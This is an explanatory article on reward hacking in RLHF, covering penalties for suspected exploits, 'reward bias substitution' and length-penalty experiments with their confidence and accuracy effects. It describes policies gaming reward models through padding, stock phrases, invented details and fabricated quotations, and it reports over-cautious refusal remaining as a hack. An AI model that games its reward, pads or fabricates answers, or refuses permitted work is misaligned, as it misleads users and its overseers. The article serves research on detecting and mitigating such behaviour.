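# What happens when penalties for suspected reward exploits are added to the RLHF reward

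## How an exploit flag becomes part of the training reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. Developers use RLHF mostly where no program can check an answer, as with advice or fiction. Because the predictions are imperfect, the language model often learns to give responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. A common remedy is to check each response for an easily computed sign that it may be a hack, such as excessive length, and subtract a penalty from the score when the sign appears. Training on the penalized score changes the probability of every response the language model might give, including those that carry no penalty.

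### From comparisons to a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard RLHF method. The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Next, the contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs of responses and trained a reward model on them. This model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

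The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If R(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of winning the comparison. Adding the same bonus to every response to a prompt would not change the predictions, because they depend only on differences in score.

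The language model in training is the policy, written π. For any prompt it spreads probability over all possible responses. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model as it stood before RLHF, which for Ouyang and colleagues was the GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations. Training looks for the policy that maximises

(average of R(x, y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they diverge, and the weight β sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text close to its training data, and an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking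 in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training runs still omit the KL penalty.

Most experiments optimise the score in one of three ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of responses that scored higher than expected, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) added a clipping rule that removes the incentive for large changes to the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

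Whatever the procedure, the score is a proxy for the true reward, meaning the actual quality of the response, which developers usually cannot observe during training. Even human labels are a noisy measure of that quality. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy.

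Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the gap between proxy and true reward changes as optimisation against the proxy increases. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimised policies against those proxies. True reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, true reward followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at d = a/b, where the whole gain has been lost.

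More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it increases the gain by about 40% at most. A heavier KL penalty is not much of a substitute for data. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect as stopping early. True reward at any given distance from the reference policy was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the reference policy, including movement that improves it. An exploit flag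 is an attempt to penalize more selectively.

### Four families of flag

An exploit flag is a number f(x, y) that software can compute without new human labels. It is larger when a response looks more like a hack. The simplest flags count something in the text. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtract λ from the reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A rule that searches for a stock phrase is another simple flag.

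Disagreement between reward models is a less obvious signal. Models trained on the same preferences with different random seeds tend to err in different places. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried subtracting the standard deviation of five reward models' scores from their average, which lowers the reward for responses the models disagree on.

A third family flags text that the reference policy would rarely produce. The direct version is −log π_ref(y | x), which is large for improbable responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a related penalty on responses that lie far from the supervised model's output in a learned feature space.

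Learned detectors are the most flexible. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) train a policy with GRPO. Every five steps, a separate language model reads a sample of 32 responses, describes in words any habits that the reward model seems to favour, and adds at most one new penalty. A smaller model then judges every response against the current list, and each penalty that applies lowers the response's reward by 0.5. One habit of this kind was opening a counselling reply with "Okay". Without penalties, the share of replies that did this rose from almost none to about 60%. *IR³* (2026) instead estimates how much of the reward comes from hacking and subtracts that part. One variant automatically raises the penalty weight while the hacking part stays above a ceiling.

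### The penalised reward and its optimum

All of these fit one formula. The policy trains on

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − Σₖ λₖ fₖ(x, y),

where λₖ, the penalty weight, is the reward that one unit of flag fₖ costs. With the KL penalty in place, one can write down the best possible policy exactly:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R′(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The result holds for any reward function. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R′ = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for R′ in the training objective leaves β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy does not affect Z, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that PPO and GRPO optimise approximations of this objective, so a trained policy may not match the formula exactly.

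In the formula, a flag multiplies a response's weight by exp(−λf/β), so the penalty's strength depends on the ratio of λ to β rather than on λ alone. With β at 0.5, a one-point penalty cuts a response's weight to about 14% of its original value. With β at 0.1, the same penalty cuts it to less than 0.01%.

A flag that applies equally to every response to a prompt cancels out, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. GRPO behaves similarly. Baldo and colleagues sample sixteen responses per prompt, and if all sixteen receive the same 0.5 penalty, the group's average also drops by 0.5 and no response gains or loses relative to the others. The penalty can therefore train away a habit only if at least one response in the group lacks it.

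When a yes-or-no flag lowers the probability of flagged responses, the unflagged responses gain that probability in proportion to the weight they already had. That weight comes from the reference policy and the reward model's score, and the formula doesn't include true reward.

### Reading a flag and optimising against it

A researcher can use a flag only to identify responses that look suspicious. The responses then come from a source that does not depend on the flag, such as a fixed test set, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution, and the researcher can check how often the flag is right about them. Once the flag is part of R′, training favours responses partly because the flag is low on them. The flag must then work on the trained policy's own output (the policy-induced distribution), and its accuracy on the audit distribution does not carry over.

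The formula shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a yes-or-no flag marks 90% of the hacks that an unpenalised policy produces, and λ/β is 5. The penalty multiplies the weight of the marked hacks by e^(−5), about 0.007, and leaves the weight of the missed ones unchanged. The flag then marks only about 6% of the remaining hacks. If half the responses were hacks initially, and the flag never marked a good response, the share of hacks drops from 50% to just under 10%. But the share of flagged responses drops from 45% to about 0.5%, so anyone who used the flag to measure hacking would conclude that it had almost disappeared.

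Reward models show the same failure to carry over. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in random seed. Their accuracies on held-out summarisation and dialogue preferences had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at the hacks they had found and retrained their reward model. Its test accuracy hardly changed (78.6% against 78.5%), and a new policy still hacked it, mostly in new ways. These results are about reward models rather than flags, but a flag enters the same objective and is subject to the same optimiser. Training can also take the policy to responses that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as "rare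 or entirely absent" from the original data.

### A worked example with three responses

In an invented example, a prompt has only three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, and β is 0.5. The reward model scores A correctly but overrates B by 1.5 points and C by 1.4. The penalty is 0.5 points per 100 tokens.

| Response | Tokens | Score | True reward | Probability, no penalty | Score after penalty | Probability, with penalty |
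|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain and correct | 120 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9% | 1.40 | 22% |
| B: padded | 400 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 70% | 1.00 | 10% |
| C: short and overconfident | 90 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 21% | 1.95 | 67% |

Without the penalty, the weights exp(R/β) are e⁴, e⁶ and e^4.8, or about 55, 403 and 122, and B has 70% of the total. With the penalty, the weights are about 16, 7 and 49. This removes most of the padding, and average length drops from 309 tokens to 128, but expected true reward also drops, from 1.44 to 1.27. Both rewards are below the 1.5 expected from picking a response at random, as the reference policy does.

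A gained from the penalty, but C gained far more. No positive weight λ can rank A above C here. A starts 0.4 points behind C and is 30 tokens longer, so a penalty of λ per 100 tokens makes the gap 0.4 + 0.3λ, which widens as λ rises. Expected true reward falls steadily from 1.44 towards 1.0, the true reward of C alone.

Length also stops being useful for detecting hacks. If B and C both count as hacks, an alarm that triggers above 200 tokens catches 77% of the hacks from the unpenalised policy but 13% of those from the penalised one. The example depends on a correlation between brevity and overconfidence, and correlations of this kind also drive the shift in trained models. Lamparth and colleagues observed a length penalty producing overconfidence in a real model. A further penalty of more than 0.55 points on overconfidence would make A score highest, but someone would have to notice C before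 adding it, and the length flag doesn't detect C.

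## Why penalising one feature pushes the policy toward another

The length penalty in the three-response example favoured an overconfident answer because that answer happened to be short. Lamparth and colleagues call such shifts reward bias substitution. In their account, penalising one property of a response also changes the properties that correlate with it, and these correlations determine whether the responses get better or worse.

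### Features and reliance

In this formalism, a feature is a function φ(x, y) that assigns a number to a response, such as its length or the confidence it expresses. The analyst fixes a list of features, none of which may duplicate the others. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to the expected true reward once the prompt and the other listed features are known. Otherwise it is structurally relevant. Both labels depend on the list. If long answers are better only because they are more thorough, length is spurious when the list includes thoroughness and relevant when it doesn't.

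To measure how much the proxy reward depends on each feature, Lamparth and colleagues use least squares to fit its scores on the audit distribution as a weighted sum of the features. The weight gᵢ, the proxy's linear reliance on feature i, describes how the score varies with that feature while the other listed features stay the same.

A single-axis mitigation is any change to the reward that brings gᵢ closer to zero. The standard version subtracts the fitted term:

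R′ = R − gᵢφᵢ.

On the audit distribution, this sets the reliance on feature i to exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. A length penalty has the same form, except that the developer usually picks λ by hand instead of estimating it. Although only one coefficient of the reward changes, the policy trained on the new reward can change along every feature, and a Gaussian model shows by how much.

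### A Gaussian policy with three features

Suppose there is only one prompt, and a response consists of three numbers: its length, its confidence and its quality. Under the reference policy each has mean 0 and variance 1, so a length of 1 means one standard deviation above the reference policy's average. The reference policy draws responses from the normal distribution N(0, Σ), where the matrix Σ holds the correlations between the features. The proxy is linear,

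R = a × length + b × confidence + w × quality,

and the true reward is w × quality alone. Length and confidence are therefore both spurious.

Let y stand for the three numbers and c for the coefficients (a, b, w). The optimal policy multiplies the reference density by exp(R/β), which gives a density with the exponent

−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + cᵀy/β.

Completing the square turns this into −½ (y − Σc/β)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − Σc/β) plus a constant, so the optimal policy is N(Σc/β, Σ). Training moves the average response to Σc/β and leaves the spread and correlations unchanged.

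Let ρ be the correlation between length and confidence and τ the correlation between length and quality, and let confidence and quality be uncorrelated. The averages under the optimal policy are then

- length: (a + ρb + τw)/β
- confidence: (ρa + b)/β
- quality: (τa + w)/β.

Removing the length term sets a to zero, which lowers average length by a/β, as intended. It also changes confidence by −ρa/β and quality by −τa/β.

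In a numerical example, β is 1, the coefficients are 1, 0.5 and 1, the length–confidence correlation is −0.5, and the length–quality correlation is 0.2.

| Policy | Length | Confidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal for the full proxy | 0.95 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Optimal with the length term removed | −0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The proxy rewarded confidence from the start, with a coefficient of 0.5. But long responses from this reference policy tend to be less confident, so the reward for length lowered confidence by 0.5 and cancelled that effect. A developer who inspected the unpenalised policy would have found its confidence exactly at the reference level and missed the reward model's existing bias, which became visible only when the length term was removed.

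The loss of quality is perhaps more surprising, since length contributes nothing to true reward. But the reference policy's longer responses were slightly better on average, so a policy that favoured length also gained some quality.

The other features change because of the KL penalty. Starting from the reference policy, shortening the average response by one unit requires a KL divergence of at least 0.50. The policy that achieves this minimum also gains 0.5 in average confidence and loses 0.2 in average quality, because it mostly shifts probability to short responses that the reference policy already produces. Keeping average confidence and quality fixed raises the minimum to 0.70. To do that, a developer would also have to penalise confidence and add a bonus for quality, which nobody can measure directly during training.

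Part of the quality loss comes instead from the reward's smaller scale. Without the length term, the scores vary less, and their standard deviation under the reference policy drops from 1.47 to 1.12. This has the same effect as a heavier KL penalty, so the new policy stays closer to the reference, at a divergence of 0.625 instead of 1.075. Lamparth and colleagues therefore define a second version of the operator, which scales the reward back up to its original size. In the example, this multiplies all three averages by 1.31, raising confidence to 0.66 and quality to 1.31, above the unpenalised policy's quality of 1.2. Confidence therefore rises with or without rescaling, but whether the penalty hurts quality depends on whether the developer rescales the reward. Many PPO implementations divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, which does some of this rescaling automatically.

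### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a penalty by how it affects true reward and by whether it changes the average of any spurious feature other than its target. The last column of the table below gives the correlations that produce each outcome in the Gaussian model when the proxy rewards length and there is no rescaling.

| Outcome | True reward | Other spurious features | Correlations |
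|---|---|---|---|
| Success | rises | no change | ρ = 0, τ < 0 |
| Success with side movement | rises | change | ρ ≠ 0, τ < 0 |
| Bias substitution | falls or stays the same | change | ρ ≠ 0, τ ≥ 0 |
| Overcorrection | falls | no change | ρ = 0, τ > 0 |
| No effect | stays the same | no change | ρ = 0, τ = 0 |

The worked example is a harmful case of bias substitution, since true reward fell. If length and quality had correlated at −0.2 instead of 0.2, the same penalty would have raised quality from 0.8 to 1.0, and confidence would still have risen by 0.5. At a fixed β, then, the penalty raises true reward only if longer responses from the reference policy are worse on average, even when the proxy overrates length.

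"No effect" refers only to true reward and the other spurious features. The penalty still shortens the responses.

Overcorrection can occur either because the penalty is too large or because the penalised feature carried real information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues propose to tell these apart by testing fractions of the penalty to see whether any does better than no penalty. If none does, reducing the penalty's weight will not fix the problem.

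The labels "success", "overcorrection" and "no effect" all require a correlation of exactly zero, which real features will hardly ever have. A study therefore has to treat small changes as zero, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest a band based on the standard error as the default. The label then depends on sample size, so a tiny rise in confidence counts as no change in a small study but as side movement in a large one. They also offer a band set as a fraction of the feature's original value, which avoids this dependence but requires someone to choose the fraction.

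A larger problem with the label "bias substitution" is that it covers movement in either direction. Suppose length correlated with confidence at +0.5 and did not correlate with quality. Removing the length term would then lower average confidence from 1.0 to 0.5 and leave true reward unchanged. The taxonomy classifies this as bias substitution, although the policy now exploits the reward model's bias toward confidence less than before. When Lamparth and colleagues tested their formulas in simulation, the second feature declined in all three settings that they label bias substitution, even though the proxy rewards it. Readers therefore need the direction of the change as well as the label to tell whether exploitation has moved.

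The taxonomy can also miss real changes. It compares averages, so a policy that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones might show no movement. It also excludes movement along structurally relevant features. Since length often carries some information about quality, a penalty on another feature could make responses much longer without the change counting as substitution.

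### Correlation instead of search

In the Gaussian model, confidence rises after the penalty only because of how it correlates with length in the reference policy. The model involves no search for a new exploit, although people often describe reward hacking that way. Its list of features is fixed, and the reward for confidence is 0.5 per unit both before and after the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues' phrase "redirected optimisation pressure" is also a little misleading here, because the penalised policy in the worked example stays closer to the reference overall than the unpenalised one.

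This explanation is easier to test than one based on loopholes, because a researcher could sample responses from the reference policy, measure the correlations between features, and predict a penalty's side effects before training.

Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that the necessary correlations exist. In work they cite, language models sometimes hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain, and reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. They also analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. If similar correlations hold in the policy being trained, a length penalty should increase both confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In their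 GRPO experiment, confidence increased but sycophancy did not change significantly. The experiment tested sycophancy by measuring whether the policy changed its answer after a user objected, which differs from siding with a poster, so the result is only weak evidence against this explanation.

A more serious gap is that Lamparth and colleagues do not report the correlation between length and confidence among their trained policy's responses to the same prompt. Σ has to describe responses to one prompt because the policy redistributes probability among the possible responses to that prompt. Hard questions tend to draw long and uncertain answers, which alone would produce a negative correlation across a whole dataset, even if length and confidence were unrelated among the answers to any single question. The Reddit analysis controls for the post, but it has only one response per model to each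 post, so it compares models with one another rather than the alternatives open to a single policy. Measuring the within-prompt correlation would take many samples per prompt but no further training.

### What holds for non-linear rewards

Linear rewards never level off. In the worked example, halving β doubles the average quality from 1.2 to 2.4, and the average grows without limit as β shrinks. Gao and colleagues analysed a similar model, in which the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. In that model, true reward lags behind the proxy but always rises with it, which does not fit the decline they saw in their experiments. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a more extreme result for a jointly Gaussian goal and error. If the goal has the larger variance, it grows without bound as selection on the proxy gets stricter, even though its correlation with the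 proxy goes to zero.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links the eventual decline in true reward to a breakdown in its correlation with the proxy. The Gaussian policy can't reproduce this breakdown because Σ stays the same however hard one optimises, so the model can explain why a penalty has side effects but not why overoptimisation happens.

Real reward models' scores are not linear in length either. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding that scores rise little with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. A constant penalty per token that is large enough to cancel the reward for length in short responses therefore lowers the scores of long ones with every extra token.

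Lamparth and colleagues extend the model by adding a term γ × length² to the proxy. The side effects keep the same signs and grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2γ/β). (If 2γ is as large as β, the reward outgrows the KL penalty and there is no optimal policy.) However, the estimated reliance on length then depends on the audit set, the responses used to estimate it. In one of their settings, an audit set of average length gives a reliance of 1.0, and removing the length term lowers true reward by 0.10. An audit set whose responses are 1.5 standard deviations shorter gives a reliance of −1.40, because the curved proxy gives lower scores to longer responses in that range. Removing a negative reliance means adding a bonus for length, and true reward rises by 0.14. The same procedure applied to the same reward model can therefore lower or raise true reward depending on the audit set, a problem they call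 audit-distribution sensitivity.

These formulas correctly predicted the outcome of every run in a test on simulated preferences, which covered eight settings with 50 runs each and 100,000 samples per run. The simulated preferences came from a reward with the same quadratic form as the fitted reward model, so the test confirms the algebra but can't show whether language models behave this way.

One part of the account needs neither linear rewards nor Gaussian responses. It follows from the factor exp(−λf/β) that a penalty applies to each response's weight. Let h be any quantity of interest, such as confidence or the true reward. Differentiating its average with respect to λ gives

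d(average of h)/dλ = −Cov(h, f)/β,

where Cov is the covariance among responses to the same prompt, under the optimal policy at the current value of λ. In the Gaussian model this covariance never changes, which is why the simple formulas hold there for penalties of any size. In general it gives the effect of a small increase in the penalty. A small penalty raises true reward if the responses with high values of f are worse than average under the policy that receives the penalty.

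The rule also works fairly well on the three-response example from the previous section, where nothing is Gaussian. From the unpenalised policy alone, it correctly predicts the overconfident answer's new probability of 67%, and it predicts an expected true reward of 1.30, close to the actual 1.27. The match is partly luck for such a large penalty, because the covariances change as the penalty increases.

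The prediction can fail badly when a high-scoring response is very rare. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy and scores 5 points more than all the others, with β at 0.5. The optimal policy gives it a probability of about 2%. If a penalty then takes 2.5 points from every other response, its probability rises to 77%. No reasonable number of samples from the reference policy would have revealed it. This is closer to what people mean by a policy finding a loophole, and it may partly explain the new hacks that Baldo and colleagues saw after retraining their reward model. But actual training uses only the responses sampled during the run, so it might never sample one this rare, even though the optimal policy gives it most of the probability.

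## Length penalties

Researchers have tried several ways to stop policies from exploiting length. Their experiments help test whether side effects like those in the Gaussian model appear in trained language models.

### Why long answers score well

People who compare two responses prefer the longer one only slightly more often than chance. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate from Findeis and colleagues (2025), who had a language model pick the longer response in pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers. Its picks matched 57.1% of the human votes. A reward model can easily learn this preference for length because the rule "pick the longer response" applied to more than 96% of the pairs.

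Training turns this small preference into a large one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 57% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of about 0.28. If two responses differ only in length and β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of producing the longer one rather than the shorter one by e^2.8, or about 17.

The preference for longer answers is partly justified. In the research that Lamparth and colleagues review, scores rise with length when the extra tokens add information, and a detailed answer can be more useful than a brief one.

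Responses can also grow longer without any learned preference for length. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a policy to satisfy written rubrics, in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present. Longer responses to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but did no better or worse on criteria that require something to be absent. Such a rubric therefore rewards adding text but offers little reward for removing it.

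### Early corrections and what followed

The most direct correction is a per-token penalty. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried one with PPO and also tried changing the preference data so that longer responses did not win more often. Lamparth and colleagues summarise the results in a survey of mitigation methods, and the figures below for the early corrections come from that survey.

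Balancing the data had different effects on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to open questions, the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also dropped, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On answers from Stack Exchange, the correlation dropped from 0.55 to −0.09, and a simulated judge preferred the new policy to the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. On RLCD, a synthetic dataset, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the judge preferred the new policy 44% of the time.

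When Bu and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to the same dataset, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, so the WebGPT result may not mean that the reward model had learned little except length. Their policy still did worse than the uncorrected policy, with GPT-4o preferring its responses in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy's in 45%. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the model before RLHF.

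Penalising length directly has also had mixed results in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Park and colleagues (2024) tested a length penalty in this method on summaries of Reddit posts. At one KL setting, GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to the dataset's about 56% of the time without the penalty and about 45% with it. Park and colleagues describe the drop as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each setting had only one training run, so neither calculation includes the variation between runs.

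*ODIN* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate length from content inside the reward model. The reward model has two outputs, or heads, on a shared network. One head's score is trained to correlate with length and the other's is trained not to, and RLHF uses only the second. On held-out data, the second head's score had almost no correlation with length. At equal response lengths, policies trained on this head scored better than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, although they were compared indirectly, by scoring each policy against the model before RLHF.

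Later attempts to reproduce ODIN's benefit were less successful. Bu and colleagues found no advantage over an uncorrected policy (28% wins, 31% losses), but they compared the policies at the same training step rather than at the same length. Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts a judge's preferences for differences in length. ODIN scored 12.19% and the uncorrected policy scored 18.97%. The model before RLHF scored 16.97%, so their ODIN run may simply have failed.

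Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. Responses averaged 228 tokens instead of 261, and GPT-4o preferred them to the uncorrected policy's in 37% of comparisons and preferred the uncorrected policy's in 28%. This fits the idea that some prompts need long answers. However, the result comes from a single run, and Bu and colleagues did not check whether other features changed. None of the 30 works in the survey measured how confident the trained policies sounded.

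### The GRPO experiment

Lamparth and colleagues did measure confidence. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model, and the prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each value. Each run had 600 steps, four responses per prompt and a β of 0.02.

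Each policy answered 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and stated the probability that each answer was right. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the probabilities don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, calculated within ten confidence bands.

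| Measure | Before RLHF | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped after an objection | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

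The heavier penalty shortened responses by 17%. The policies also became less accurate on trivia and slightly more confident, and their confidence predicted less reliably whether they were right. Lamparth and colleagues report that all of these changes are statistically significant at λ = 8. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed the same. Sycophancy (last row) showed no consistent trend.

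The policies trained without a penalty stayed close to the original model on confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the damage as harmful bias substitution, in which the penalty discourages hedging and so makes answers shorter and more confident.

Training cut off every response at 256 tokens, which limits how far this result generalises because the policies had little room to become verbose. Without a penalty, they averaged only 12 tokens more than the original model, and the heavier penalty pushed them 22 tokens below it. The experiment therefore mostly tests the effect of a penalty that makes a policy terser than the original model, rather than one that removes a large length exploit.

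The runs also probably ended far from the optimal policy. At λ = 8 and β = 0.02, each extra token should multiply a response's weight under that policy by e^(−4), a cut of 98%. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the effective size of the penalty, but a policy near the optimum would almost certainly write far fewer than 170 tokens. With more training, the side effects might have grown, shrunk or changed.

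### Were the answers just too short?

The lost accuracy might have a simpler cause than a shift towards confidence, because penalties can shorten answers until they are wrong. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model trained on maths with a different length penalty. Asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one line of garbled working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. Accuracy on 500 maths problems was 60.5% with one version of that penalty and 87.2% with ordinary GRPO.

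Trivia answers are less vulnerable to this because they consist of a guess and a probability, with little working to remove. But a policy trained to save tokens could still give only part of a name, leave out the guess or decline to answer. Lamparth and colleagues measured length on UltraFeedback prompts, not the trivia questions, and did not count refusals. They consider refusals an unlikely explanation for the fall in accuracy because the fall does not depend on the scale of the confidence scores and the grader checks answers against a reference. Neither point rules refusals out, since a grader comparing a refusal with the reference would mark it wrong.

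The stable MMLU score suggests that the policies kept their general knowledge, but it doesn't settle the question either, because each answer is a single letter, which a length penalty cannot shorten.

A rough calculation shows how much of the result a loss of accuracy alone would explain. If the penalty made a random 27% of the previously correct answers wrong and left every stated probability unchanged, accuracy would fall from 0.56 to 0.41. About a quarter of the wrong answers would be new errors, with probabilities that look just like those of the remaining correct answers. The AUROC would be 0.72 against the original errors and 0.5 against the new ones, for a weighted average of 0.66, compared with the measured 0.65. Calibration error would be at least 0.39, compared with the measured 0.41.

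The lost accuracy, whatever caused it, could therefore explain the fall in AUROC and most of the rise in calibration error. The only separate evidence that the policy moved along the confidence axis is the rise in stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, which accounts for about a fifth of the increase in the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

Accuracy at λ = 8 varied widely between runs, which is another reason for caution. The 95% interval is 0.29 to 0.52, but with 1,000 questions per run, sampling error alone would give an interval of only about 0.03. Some runs must therefore have lost much more accuracy than others. This looks more like a failure in particular runs, such as missing or malformed answers, than a similar shift in every policy, though four runs are too few to be sure.

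The experiment is good evidence that this penalty made the policies worse, but weaker evidence that they became worse by exploiting confidence. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the reward depends more on confidence after the penalty. They suggest checking whether more confident responses to the same prompt score higher when length is held constant. Recording the length and completeness of the trivia answers would test the simpler explanation without any new training.

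### Does the padding survive?

A penalised policy might also shorten its responses by removing useful text while keeping stock phrases, lists and restatements of the question. A per-token penalty creates some incentive for this. If the reward were a sum over the parts of a response, a part would be worth keeping whenever it added more reward than its tokens lost to the penalty. At λ = 8, a five-token opening phrase has to add 0.4 points, while a 40-token caveat has to add 3.2. A short phrase that the reward model overrates could easily be kept while the caveat is cut. Real reward models score the whole response at once, so this is only a rough guide.

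There is good evidence that reward models encourage such phrases, at least when nothing penalises them. Baldo and colleagues studied counselling replies and found that more than 90% of those from the unpenalised policy contained at least one habit on their list, and the average reply contained more than four. The number per reply almost tripled during training. Many replies combined several habits, such as the "Okay" opening and a closing question that offered two options. Such habits even appeared in the policy's reasoning, which most reward models do not score.

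These habits are partly separate from length. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes three patterns in responses from ordinary PPO training: verbosity, inserting impressive words into incoherent text, and staying on topic without answering the question. One largely meaningless response was full of aerospace terms. Another discussed Caribbean travel at length but never gave the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user had asked for.

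In an audit of the Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote responses to add or remove particular attributes without changing the length. The reward model scored responses higher when they had any of 10 of the 17 attributes, even though a stronger language model disfavored those attributes. The 10 included invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A length penalty does not discourage a false detail that replaces a true one of the same length.

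The claim that policies keep their padding under a length penalty is plausible, but the evidence for it so far is indirect. Baldo and colleagues counted habits and Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty, but neither study did both. A direct test would count stock phrases per 100 tokens before and after the penalty. A response that shrank from 204 to 170 tokens and kept all its stock phrases would have 20% more of them per token.

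Lamparth and colleagues cite one earlier case of hacking that persisted after a length penalty, from *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) by Miao and colleagues. Miao and colleagues mainly study a different warning sign, a change in the network's final layer that is larger in hacked responses than in normal ones, but they also re-tested Singhal and colleagues' per-token penalty on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the penalised policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training, and the remaining hack was over-cautious refusal.

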